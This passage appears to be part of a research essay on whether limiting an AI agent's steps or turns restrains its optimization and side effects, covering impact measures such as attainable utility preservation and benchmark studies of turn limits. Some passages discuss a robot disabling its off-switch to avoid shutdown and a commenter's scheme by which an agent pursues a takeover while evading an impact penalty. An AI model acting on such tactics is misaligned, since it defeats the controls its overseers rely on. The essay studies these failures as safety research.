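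The inequality also does not limit destruction that requires no observation. An agent that overwrites a one-gigabyte disk with zeros can remove up to eight billion bits of entropy without reading any files. That entire reduction counts toward ΔH_open, which a cap on observations does not affect. Touchette and Lloyd point out that control requires more than limiting entropy. Overwriting the disk puts it in a definite state, but probably not the state its owner wanted.

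A cap on observations matters more when the system changes by itself. In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If they double at every step, uncertainty grows by one bit per step, and a controller has to take in at least one bit per step to stop that growth. Touchette and Lloyd calculate the required rate for the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces chaotic behavior. A controller that runs out of observations there soon loses control. The cap matters less for an agent that edits files, since an edit from turn 3 is usually still there at turn 30. An agent that trades shares or runs a busy server is closer to the chaotic case.

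A more recent definition of optimization pressure also leaves out the number of steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, represent pressure by a number, λ. Their agent starts from the policies it would choose in ignorance of its environment, where a policy is a complete plan of behavior. It then chooses policies so as to maximize

λ × (expected reward) − (divergence from the uninformed choice)

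where the divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose there are eight policies, an uninformed agent is equally likely to pick any of them, and only one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn nothing. At λ = 0, the agent picks the rewarding policy one time in eight. With natural logarithms in the divergence, it does so about half the time at λ = 2 and about 95 percent of the time at λ = 5. A policy in this formula could be a single action or a million.

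Marklund and colleagues discuss early stopping as one way to restrain an agent. It lets the agent learn from its environment only for a limited period, which they interpret as a limit on how much information the agent acquires. Early stopping usually means stopping a model's training, so the parallel with a step limit on a trained model is loose. But an agent exploring an unfamiliar codebase is also learning about its environment, and a step limit can end that learning early.

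### Fifty bits that unlock a million

Observing n extra bits can add more than n bits of optimization. This disproves a conjecture by John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of agents, that the gain could be at most n bits. His conjecture sounds very similar to Touchette and Lloyd's result.

Wentworth measured optimization by giving the agent a random goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. The onlooker learns nothing if the agent has no control, and learns more the more closely the agent can make the world match its goal.

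The counterexample is a device that accepts a million-bit message and a 50-bit password. The outcome is the message if the password is right and all zeros if it is wrong. An agent that doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. An agent that has seen the password controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation have added a million bits of optimization.

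This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the two results compare the observing agent with different blind ones. Suppose the password protects a disk that holds a million unknown bits. ΔH_open is the most entropy a blind controller could remove across all starting situations, including one where the password is always the same. In that situation, a controller that always enters that password can fill the disk with zeros and remove a million bits of entropy. So ΔH_open is about a million, and the inequality allows an agent that reads the password to remove up to about a million bits plus 50. Wentworth's blind agent faces a random password, so it can remove almost no entropy.

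The two results also measure different things. Filling the disk with zeros removes as much entropy as filling it with a message of the agent's choice, but only the message provides evidence about a goal.

Wentworth's comparison is more useful for judging a step limit, because an agent that the harness stops before it finds the password still faces the actual lock, and it doesn't help that some other lock would have been easy. Fifty bits fit into four tokens, so how much a cap restricts the agent depends on how soon it can find the password. A cap of 100 file reads is a severe restriction if the administrator's password is in the 101st file, and hardly a restriction if it is in the first.

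Computer systems are full of passwords and access keys, so a short secret phrase can have huge effects there, though this seems rare in the physical world. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noted that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has far more optimization power than Einstein. Guarding the password would restrain such an agent more than limiting how many files it may read.

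### The trouble with the reference distribution

The choice of reference distribution can change a score enormously. Return to the walker on the street grid, and suppose the walker wants to get as far north as possible and walks 20 blocks north. This is the best of the possible results, but its score could be almost anything:

| Assumed alternative | Power |
|---|---|
| A random route of 20 blocks | 40 bits |
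| A random corner among the 441 within reach | 8.8 bits |
| A commuter who always walks north | 0 bits |
| Nobody walking at all | Infinite |

The ceiling of N log₂ k holds when the alternative is a random route, and the walker reaches it exactly. It fails when the alternative is that nobody walks, which is often the realistic case. When a developer switches off a coding agent, nobody runs random commands instead. The files stay as they are, so any change the agent makes counts as infinite optimization.

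The ten million matching bits raise the same problem. They score 9,999,999 bits when compared with random strings, but if a ten-token command produces them and the reference is ten random tokens, the score can't exceed about 166 bits.

Even the size of the space of outcomes can be arbitrary. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of finding a short program that reproduces the human genome. Counting all programs under ten gigabytes instead of all those under one gigabyte hardly changes the difficulty of the search, but it greatly changes the share of programs at least as good as the one found, and so the score.

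A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default distribution should make tacos less likely in the desert. But to decide how much less likely, we already need to know how hard it is to get one there, which is close to what we wanted to measure.

Another commenter there worried that if we knew an agent's workings completely, nothing it did would surprise us, and it would no longer count as an optimizer. A defender of the measure answered that surprise should be judged by how unlikely the result would seem if we believed there was no optimizer. This answers the worry, but someone must still decide what the world would look like without the optimizer.

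If an agent prefers outcome B to outcome A, B scores at least as many bits as A whichever reference is chosen, because every outcome at least as good as B is also at least as good as A. A researcher who gives the same agent 50 turns and then 400 can therefore check whether the longer runs end with better outcomes without choosing a reference. But the number of bits the extra 350 turns added is undefined until someone chooses one.

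## What theory says about the number of actions and side effects

*Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky's Arbital notes on AI systems for limited tasks, lists getting an AI to try less hard and getting it to change less of the world as separate problems. An AI with "mild optimization", asked to paint one car pink, paints one car and stops, because it isn't trying very hard to maximize its score. A "low impact" AI paints the car while changing as little else as it can.

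An agent can optimize mildly without having low impact, and vice versa. A mild agent might use the first method it finds and send one command to a robotic paint shop, which then repaints all 500 cars on the lot. The agent hardly searched, but its impact is huge. A low-impact agent might instead paint the right car, then spend a month hunting for stray flecks of paint and for ways to disturb the surrounding air a little less. Its impact is tiny, but it is optimizing as hard as it can. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) quotes a warning that driving impact toward zero like this could cause problems of its own. Turner at first suspected that mild optimization and low impact were really the same problem, but came to think otherwise.

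A limit of ten actions would cut short the month of fleck-hunting but allow the command to the paint shop. In this example, the limit makes an agent milder without lowering its impact. To find out whether that holds generally, we need a definition of footprint precise enough to compare with a count of actions.

### Measuring footprint without counting actions

Researchers call such a definition an impact measure. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that most proposals subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty depends on how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the world in which the agent did nothing, and a weight sets how much the penalty matters. Like optimization power in bits, these measures depend on the choice of comparison, and none of them has a term for the number of actions.

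Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the basic form as:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the agent's success at its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on impact. Armstrong and Levinstein put a ceiling on u, so that an agent can't make up for a large impact by producing ever more paperclips. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. One of their several versions of R is:

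R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

X means that the AI came on, and ¬X means that it didn't. V is a set of readings for millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any set of readings.

Suppose V records only one item, whether Shanghai shares close higher tomorrow. If the AI moves the probability from 52 to 53 percent, R is 0.01. If it rigs the market so that shares are certain to close higher, R is 0.48, regardless of how many trades that took.

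R compares probabilities, so unpredictable consequences add little to it. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes a breakfast with apricots for a capricious voter, who then tips a very close election to Alice, partly because of the apricots. They don't want to call that high impact, since all sorts of small things could have swung such an election.

Relative reachability, a measure from Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and her colleagues, penalizes an agent for destroying options. As Krakovna explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), it compares the states of the world that the agent can still reach with those it could have reached after doing nothing:

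penalty = average over all states x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x), 0)

In the simplest version, reach is 1 if the agent can get to x and 0 if it can't. A finer version uses γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed to get to x and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99, a state 100 steps away scores about 0.37, and an unreachable state scores zero. The penalty for breaking a vase is therefore smaller if the agent could mend it in 100 steps than if it could never mend it. The formula counts the steps the agent would need from its current state, not those it has already taken.

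In Krakovna's main test, a box stands between an agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck permanently. A longer route pushes the box in another direction, so the agent can still move it afterwards. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so a simple check for reversibility treats them alike, but relative reachability penalizes the corner route more. In this test, a tight enough step limit would leave the agent only the shortest route, which does the most lasting damage.

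Attainable utility preservation (AUP) asks about goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a list of extra goals and penalize each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

- s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ is doing nothing.
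- Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could earn on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
- R is the reward for the real task, and λ is the weight on the penalty.
- scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes penalties comparable across situations.

Turner's 2018 post gives an example with four extra goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being in a closet and being outside it. If the agent knocks over a paint bucket, it can no longer have an unpainted floor. If it enters the closet through a one-way door, it cannot get out or reach the paint, so it loses two goals. Each is a single action, but the penalty, averaged over the four goals, is 1/4 for the bucket and 1/2 for the door.

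AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds where every run ended after at most 20 steps. In their version of the box test, agents began to cause the side effect when λ, the weight on the penalty, was small. The step limit was the same at every setting, so the difference came from λ. The extra goals were random, and five were enough. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds a version of AUP into a design for agents that accept correction.

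All three measures require someone to estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. That is feasible in a small grid world, but Turner wrote in 2018 that he did not know how to make AUP practical without giving up some of its desirable properties. A step counter takes a few lines of code, so it would be a convenient substitute if it gave roughly the same results.

### Many small actions or a few large ones

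An agent can get around a limit on the size of each action by splitting a large action into several small ones, and around a limit on the number of actions by combining several into one. Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies. If the company limits each purchase to $100, the agent can still spend $10,000 by making a hundred purchases. If it instead limits the agent to three purchases, the agent can spend $10,000 on one of them.

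A limit of three purchases and a limit of $100 per purchase together cap spending at $300. More generally, if footprints are additive, N actions with footprints of at most m each have a total footprint of at most N × m. A step limit sets only N. To cap the total footprint, the developer also has to set m by restricting what one action can do, for instance by removing the delete command or limiting the number of recipients of an email.

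Turner's 2018 post deals with splitting by penalizing each action in a plan separately and adding up the penalties. Suppose an agent plans to open a door, cross the room and sit down. The method finds the penalty for crossing the room by comparing a plan where the agent opens the door and then does nothing with one where it also crosses the room before doing nothing.

Splitting an action into smaller ones can't reduce the total penalty. Suppose one action lowers the agent's attainable score on some extra goal from 10 to 4, for a penalty of 6. If the agent gets there in two steps, from 10 to 7 and from 7 to 4, the penalties are 3 and 3. If the score first rises to 12 and then drops to 4, the penalties are 2 and 8, for a total of 10. This is an example of the triangle inequality, the rule that a trip with a stop is never shorter than the direct one.

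But the total can rise even when the agent does no extra damage. An agent that picks up a tool and puts it back might raise a score from 10 to 11 and then lower it to 10 again. The penalty is 2 if those count as two actions and 0 if they count as one. So the 2018 version of AUP prevents an agent from hiding harm by splitting it across several actions, but it shares a flaw with step counts, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the work.

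Some readers suggested that the penalty shouldn't depend on how the actions are divided, and Turner listed this as an open question. Comparing only the whole plan with inaction would help, but the agent might then judge the same plan differently once it was partway through. In a later comment, Turner reported a tentative reformulation that seemed to give the same penalty for any division.

Extra actions can also reduce a penalty if the agent takes them early enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a follow-up paper on AUP, shows that the measure penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly. If the agent backed up the customer database before deleting it, the deletion would therefore receive a light penalty instead of a heavy one.

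An extra action can reduce the damage an agent causes without reducing its measured impact. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A version of AUP that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and the penalty stays the same if the agent then closes the door and saves the vase.

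### Long plans made of small steps

A measure that compares each action with doing nothing for just one step can underrate a plan whose harm comes later. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately appears to gain only one step. If staying on is the only extra goal, the penalty is 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ of 0.996. The simplest version of AUP failed their test of this kind.

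The usual remedy is to look further ahead. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing more, so a one-step comparison made then shows no harm. At the moment of the drop, the agent should instead compare what it predicts will happen if it lets go and then does nothing with what it predicts will happen if it never lets go.

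A commenter on Turner's 2018 proposal described how a long plan might still escape the penalty. Suppose an agent can seize control in 100 steps, or 101 if it pauses once. Each step of the plan then carries a small penalty, because it brings the takeover one step closer than a pause would. So the agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step if it never pauses. It now gains control after 101 steps whether it pauses once or not at all, so each step of the takeover carries no penalty.

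Turner replied that the device wouldn't affect the proposal's long-term penalty, which is based on what would happen if the agent stopped acting for good after each step. A separate rule would penalize any action that brought the agent no closer to its assigned goal than doing nothing, which should rule out building the device. The commenter answered that a second device could undo the agent's effects whenever the agent stopped for good, and that the separate rule would block ordinary work, since the first of five steps in making a paperclip may achieve nothing by itself. Turner accepted that the rule might block some useful actions but thought it could be improved, and they didn't settle the question.

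A step limit of 50 would stop that takeover halfway without any of this machinery, as long as the agent couldn't continue in a second run or combine several steps into one action. The footprint reading is most persuasive here because the harm requires many steps and the early ones do little by themselves.

Stopping halfway can also cause harm. Turner's post notes that some low-impact plans have high-impact beginnings. The renaming job that stopped after 12 of 200 files was one of these. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that stops acting while driving on a highway will probably crash. A step limit forces the agent to stop, so developers should use one only where stopping is safe or someone else can take over.

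### A hundred actions, one of them enormous

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a run. Ninety-nine have a footprint of 1 each, and one, at a random position, has a footprint of 10,000. The run's total footprint is 10,099.

With a cap of 50, there is an even chance that the large action comes early enough to happen. If it does, the footprint is 10,049, and if it doesn't, the footprint is 50. Other caps work the same way:

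| Cap | Chance of the large action | Footprint if it happens | Footprint if it doesn't | Average footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 10,099 | n/a | 10,099 |
| 50 | 50% | 10,049 | 50 | 5,049.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 10,009 | 10 | 1,009.9 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 100.99 |

The average footprint falls in proportion to the cap, as a defender of the footprint reading would expect, but no single run's footprint is close to that average. A cap of 50 halves the chance of the large action but doesn't change its size. If the same total were spread evenly, at 100.99 per action, a cap of 50 would halve the footprint of every run.

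A rule that blocks any action larger than 100 does better than every cap in the table. It leaves a footprint of 99, slightly below the average for a cap of one, and the agent still completes 99 of its 100 actions. But someone has to recognize the large action before it happens.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a large impact. Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be useful without any information about human values. She mentions the example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which people might mind only if the water is special in some way.

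The even chance depends on the large action being equally likely at any point. If it usually comes first, as in the database deletion, a cap of 50 does almost nothing to prevent it.

The benefit also disappears if the user still needs the other 50 actions and starts the agent again. The large action will then happen in one run or the other, unless someone uses the break to check what the agent is about to do.

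A count of actions is a reasonable substitute for footprint when the actions are similar in size and easy to reverse, and the harness counts each one separately. Reversibility limits the harm from one action to roughly the effort of undoing it, plus any damage that occurs in the meantime. This provides m, the bound on harm per action, which a step limit lacks. For example, if an agent edits one paragraph at a time in a document with saved versions, 40 edits take about twice as long to review and reverse as 20.

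The number of actions fails as a measure of side effects when a few actions do most of the harm, so its usefulness depends heavily on what share of real agents' actions are irreversible. It also fails when one command can make thousands of changes, or when later steps repair what earlier ones broke. If an agent editing a document can also email it to every customer, the number of edits is almost no guide to the damage the agent could do.

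## Experiments on how much more agents achieve with more steps

Researchers can test whether extra turns help by giving the same model the same tasks under different limits. Gao and Peng (2026) did this in *More with Less*, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python software. In each task, the agent gets the report and the code and has to write a fix, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

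Gao and Peng tested three leading models of 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1. Each model first worked without a turn limit until it signalled that the task was finished. They then set limits for each model at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its run lengths. Claude's limits were 44, 52 and 64 turns. Gemini usually needed fewer turns, so its limits were lower, starting at 19. After every tool result, the harness showed the agent how many turns it had left. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100.

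| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 60 | 26 | 49 |
| 50th percentile | 63 | 52 | 57 |
| 75th percentile | 71 | 65 | 57 |
| None | 75 | 63 | 62 |

Looser limits generally led to more correct fixes, as the pressure reading predicts. Much of the loss under tight limits came from agents not finishing their work. With a limit of 19 turns, for example, Gemini produced no fix for 63 of the tasks.

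But Claude solved far more tasks under the limit than the length of its unlimited runs would suggest. About three quarters of those runs took more than 44 turns. Gao and Peng calculate that if the harness had stopped them at 44 turns without warning, Claude would have solved 24 tasks. When it knew about the limit, it solved 60. The 60 comes from new runs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Claude could evidently do much of the same work in fewer turns. Isolating the effect of the reminder itself requires a placebo, which a separate trial of stated budgets used.

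Gemini solved two more tasks with its loosest limit than with no limit. Gao and Peng suggest that a moderate sense of urgency kept it focused. They ran each setting only once, though, and a difference of two tasks in 100 could easily be luck. They also chose one task that Gemini had solved with the limit but not without it, and repeated it ten times in each setting. Gemini solved it eight times with the limit and four times without, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

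Gao and Peng also tried one-time extensions. Claude, for example, started with 44 turns and got 8 more if it ran out, for a maximum of 52, the same as the middle limit. Across the three models and two versions of this scheme, the agents solved between one task fewer and three tasks more than under a fixed limit with the same maximum, and they cost 6 to 24 percent less. The saving seems to come from agents finishing sooner when the harness shows them a smaller limit. Gao and Peng instead attribute it to giving extra turns only to the tasks that need them, but an agent with a fixed limit of 52 can also stop early on an easy task.

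### Why later turns cost more

Under its loosest limit, Claude took 13 percent fewer turns than with no limit and used 24 percent fewer input tokens. Gemini took 28 percent fewer turns and used 65 percent fewer input tokens. The limits mostly cut off the ends of long runs, where turns use the most input tokens.

They are expensive because, as noted earlier, each call resends the conversation so far. Suppose a run starts with C tokens of instructions and each turn adds g tokens. Turn number t then sends C + (t − 1)g tokens, and a run of T turns sends

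total input = T × C + g × T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of T, and in a long run it is larger than the first. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 more added each turn, a run of 50 turns sends about 1.5 million tokens in total, and a run of 100 turns sends about 5.5 million, of which the hundredth turn sends 104,000.

Cost usually grows more slowly than the token count because caching discounts reused prompt text. Gao and Peng switched caching off, so their dollar savings may not carry over to an agent that uses it. In *TurnCost* (October 2026), Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of 600 published coding runs with near-perfect caching. About 98.6 percent of the input tokens came from the cache, at an assumed tenth of the normal price. Cost grew roughly as the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. If cost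 had grown as the square of the number of turns, doubling them would have multiplied it by four.

The exponent is well below 2 partly because cached tokens are cheap, so more of the bill comes from new text, whose cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. The longer runs also had shorter tool results. The tenth of runs with the fewest turns had a median of 36 turns and a median tool result of 655 tokens, while the tenth with the most turns had medians of 168 turns and 334 tokens. The median cost was seven times as high in the group with the most turns.

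The number of turns alone explained 84 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of the tool results explained only 4 percent. Kumar and Pandey acknowledge that this is partly arithmetic, because a run's cost is the sum of its turns' costs. The collection also left out runs that had reached their iteration limit, which probably included some of the longest and most expensive. Still, for agents like these, the number of turns is a good guide to spending, and so to one kind of effort. This doesn't show that the spending achieved anything, and Kumar and Pandey don't claim that the agents could have solved the same tasks in fewer turns.

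### Acting longer and thinking longer

An agent that does better with more turns may be benefiting only from the extra computation, since each action gives the model another chance to think. To separate the effect of acting from the effect of computation, researchers have to compare an agent that acts more with one that uses the same computation to think more.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on 62 tasks from WebArena, which uses working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent used a small model, Gemma 3 12B, and could click, type, scroll, go back, search, or stop and answer. It had a limit of 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

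Shen and colleagues made the agent act longer by asking it to think again once it said it was finished. It could then confirm its answer or carry on working, and it carried on about a quarter of the time. In one case, the agent had stopped because the address book already displayed the desired address. When asked to check, it noted that the task was to change the address and decided to click the edit button.

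Repeated checks of this kind raised the success rate from 23 percent to at least 28 percent. Shen and colleagues then tried two other ways of using an equivalent number of tokens. In one, the agent was told to keep thinking before it committed to each action. In the other, it proposed three, five or seven actions at each step and took the one it had proposed most often. Both methods gained less than 3 percent. The agent that thought longer changed its chosen action only 15 percent of the time, and most of those changes just reordered parts of the task.

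This is the best evidence so far that actions add optimization beyond the computation they use. Shen and colleagues argue that this is because an action brings new information from the website, while further thinking only rearranges what the agent already has. That fits the theory, in which an agent gains mainly from feedback.

The evidence is thin, since five percentage points on 62 tasks is about three tasks. Some of the benefit may also have come from the timing of the extra checks, which happened just after the agent had decided to stop. The agent that forgot to edit the address only needed to reread its instructions to see its mistake. But too many checks confused the agent and led it to replace right answers with wrong ones, and success on the map tasks fell.

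In these experiments, the agent usually stopped long before step 30, so raising the limit to 60 would probably have changed nothing. The improvement came from a prompt that kept the agent from stopping too soon. Shen and colleagues later trained the model on runs that gradually became longer, and it improved by 8 percent on WebArena and 9 percent on another web benchmark. Because the training changed the model as well as the length of its runs, this result is weaker evidence about the effect of length alone.

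### Where the gains stop

EpiBench tests agents on 102 short research projects in computer vision and machine learning. Each project is a chain of questions that the agent must answer by finding papers, reading their figures and tables, and combining what it finds. A project counts as a success only if every answer is right. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set the maximum number of tool calls at 5, 10 or 15. An agent that used all its calls got one chance to answer from what it had already found.

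The tested models succeeded more often when the step limit rose from 5 to 10, but raising it to 15 made little difference. Failures caused by running out of steps fell sharply between 5 and 10 and only slightly after that. Dong and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as matching the wrong pieces of evidence.

The rules of the test may explain part of this plateau. When the last question depended on earlier findings, Dong and colleagues turned off the agent's tools for that question, so it had to rely on memory. Raising the limit from 10 to 15 therefore gave the agent no extra tool calls there. GPT-5.2, the best model, answered 88 percent of the earlier questions correctly but only 59 percent of the final ones. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools on the final question, success rose substantially.

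*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) found that the same extra steps could be useful or useless depending on the agent's instructions. Shepard and Albrecht ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. Some runs had no guidance about the software, some had a short file with an outline of the code and general advice, and some had a refined version of that file. The model had produced the refined version by attempting invented bugs and revising the advice wherever its attempts fell short. The refined file for Django, a web framework, named particular files to trace and tests to run.

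| Guidance | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 27.6% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| General | 21.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Refined | 24.2% | 23.4% | 30.8% | 33.0% |

Without guidance, the agent did about as well with 25 steps as with 200, even though the longer runs used 2.3 times as many tokens. It wrote most of its fixes in the first 25 steps and only 4 percent of them after step 100. With refined guidance, 12.6 percent of its fixes came after step 100, and the success rate rose by almost nine percentage points between 25 steps and 200.

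At 50 steps, the agent did worse with the refined guidance than with the general guidance. Shepard and Albrecht think this is because the refined guidance told the agent to reproduce a bug and trace its cause before fixing it, and 50 steps were often too few to finish all of that. If so, a step limit can hurt an agent that follows a careful procedure more than it hurts one that edits straight away.

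The figures for 200 steps are averages of four trials, but the others come from one trial each. At 200 steps, the unguided agent's success rate ranged from 22.8 to 27.8 percent across trials, and all its results at the other limits fall within that range. Its apparent drop from 27.6 to 23.6 percent is therefore probably noise. Shepard and Albrecht examined 43 tasks that the agent solved with 50 steps but failed with 100. In 18 of them, the two runs had explored different paths, and in only two, the agent had written a correct fix and then spoiled it.

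The flat line may also be partly due to the agent's short memory. To keep prompts cheap, Shepard and Albrecht limited the model to about 16,000 tokens of context and cut command outputs to about 3,000 characters. By step 150, the agent may no longer have its early findings in context to build on. The unguided line might rise for a model with a larger context limit.

### When the limit hides the answer

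Suppose five runs of an agent would need 20, 30, 50, 70 and 90 turns to finish. Under a limit of 60, only the first three finish, in an average of about 33 turns, while the average for all five would be 52. Statisticians call the last two runs censored, because the researcher knows only that they needed more than 60 turns. Leaving them out of the average underestimates how many turns the work takes, and counting them as failures makes the agent look less capable than it is.

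*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, August 2026) examines how the wording of a request affects its cost, using 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five SWE-bench Verified tasks. The task descriptions ranged from a detailed specification to a few sentences about what the user wanted. Smékal first set a limit of 60 turns, and 112 runs reached it. Sparse descriptions had the most runs cut off, because agents working from them tend to take more turns. Smékal repeated all 112 runs with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 completed successfully.

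In the final data, Smékal found that the description had no reliable effect on the share of tasks solved. Cutting the specification down to the user's story raised turns by 16 percent and cost by 30 percent, but the agent solved nearly as many tasks. With the original limit, sparse descriptions would have seemed to make the agent fail more often.

The 108 successes don't prove that each of those runs needed more than 60 turns. Smékal restarted them from the beginning instead of continuing from turn 60, and the same request can take quite different numbers of turns each time, so some may have finished within 60 turns on the second attempt. Kimi K3 also solved four of the five tasks at least 98 percent of the time, so most of the stopped runs were probably on their way to a correct fix.

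On harder tasks, runs that reach a limit may be much less likely to succeed if allowed to continue. Researchers who report a plateau should therefore also report how many runs the limit stopped. Dong and colleagues did this for EpiBench, which makes their plateau between 10 and 15 tool calls more convincing.

### Why stronger models take fewer turns

The largest differences in turn count appear between models. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) connected coding agents to simulated robots and asked them to do household jobs such as putting an object in a drawer. The agents wrote and ran programs that read the cameras and moved the arms. Three Claude models each made 200 attempts at one set of tasks, with the same harness and a limit of 500 turns.

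| Model | Solved | Solved within 100 turns | Median turns | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 24% | 1% | 301 | $93.30 |
| Opus 5 | 72.5% | 50% | 103 | $18.90 |
| Fable 5.1 | 75% | 61% | 73 | $11.20 |

Sonnet 5 took the most turns of the three models but solved the fewest tasks, so the number of turns did not measure how strongly each agent pushed outcomes toward its goal.

More turns helped each model. Opus 5 had solved 50 percent of its tasks by turn 100, 66 percent by turn 150 and 70 percent by turn 200. Sonnet 5 kept solving more tasks until about turn 400.

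A simple calculation shows how both patterns can occur together. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of completing a task on every turn. It needs 1/p turns on average, and its chance of finishing within N turns is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Give a weak model a chance of 0.5 percent per turn and a strong model a chance of 2 percent:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns needed | 200 | 50 |
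| Finished within 100 turns | 39% | 87% |
| Finished within 400 turns | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Both models achieve more when the limit rises from 100 to 400 turns. The strong model achieves more at either limit and uses fewer turns because it accomplishes more in each one. In the same way, extra hours usually help a person get more done, but a beginner may spend all day on a repair that takes an expert an hour.

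Real agents' chance of success varies from turn to turn, and they seem unable to do some tasks however many turns they get. Sonnet 5 leveled off at 24 percent, well below the other two. It reached the 500-turn limit in 22 percent of its runs, and none of those runs succeeded. Nobody knows how many would have succeeded with 1,000 turns, but its slow progress after turn 400 suggests that few would.

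Turn counts can also mislead within a single model. The median failed run of Opus 5 took 131 turns, and the median successful one took 97. Difficult tasks probably both take longer and fail more often, so this gap doesn't show that extra turns hurt. To learn whether extra turns help, a researcher has to compare different limits on the same tasks, as the figures for turns 100, 150 and 200 do.

Even this pattern isn't universal. Chu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a different harness, Codex. At its high reasoning setting, it solved 69 percent of the tasks, and its failed runs were slightly shorter than its successful ones, with a median of 86 turns against 97. Its median turn contained 122 output tokens, against 1,058 for Opus 5. Both the model and the harness differed, so it's impossible to say which produced the contrast.

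Chu and colleagues calculated the success rate at each number of turns by checking when each recorded run first succeeded. The figures therefore describe a limit that the agent doesn't know about. In Gao and Peng's study, Claude did much better when it knew its limit than when they applied the limit to its old runs afterward. If the same holds for robots, Opus 5 might solve more than 50 percent of its tasks when told that it has 100 turns.

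Models rank in a similar order on office work. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 406 assignments from simulated companies. One assignment is to make a spreadsheet comparing two ways of clamping a machine part, with code to reproduce the calculations. The researchers scored the work agents had finished by 8, 16, 24, 32 and 48 turns, giving partial credit for each requirement met.

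GPT-6 Astra reached an average score of 40 percent within 16 turns, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18, DeepSeek V4-Pro within 22, DeepSeek V4-Flash within 24 and Kimi-K2.5 within 42. They rank in the same order by the share of assignments they completed in full, from 74 percent for Astra to 5 percent for Kimi. A run earned no score until it ended, so an agent with a nearly complete spreadsheet at turn 16 counted the same as one that had barely begun.

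The harness also made a large difference. DeepSeek V4-Flash scored 61.9 percent in Wei and colleagues' harness, 48.6 percent in Pi and 40.7 percent in OpenCode. The harnesses gave it different prompts and tools, so it could do more with the same number of turns in some than in others.

If a developer had capped the robot agents at 100 turns without telling them, Sonnet 5's success rate would have fallen from 24 percent to 1 percent, and Fable 5.1's from 75 percent to 61 percent. A cap that severely restrains today's model may hardly restrain its successor, so developers would have to lower the cap as models improve to keep the same degree of restraint. A single cap across several models also restrains the least capable ones most, which is the opposite of what someone worried about powerful agents would want.

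### What a solved task leaves out

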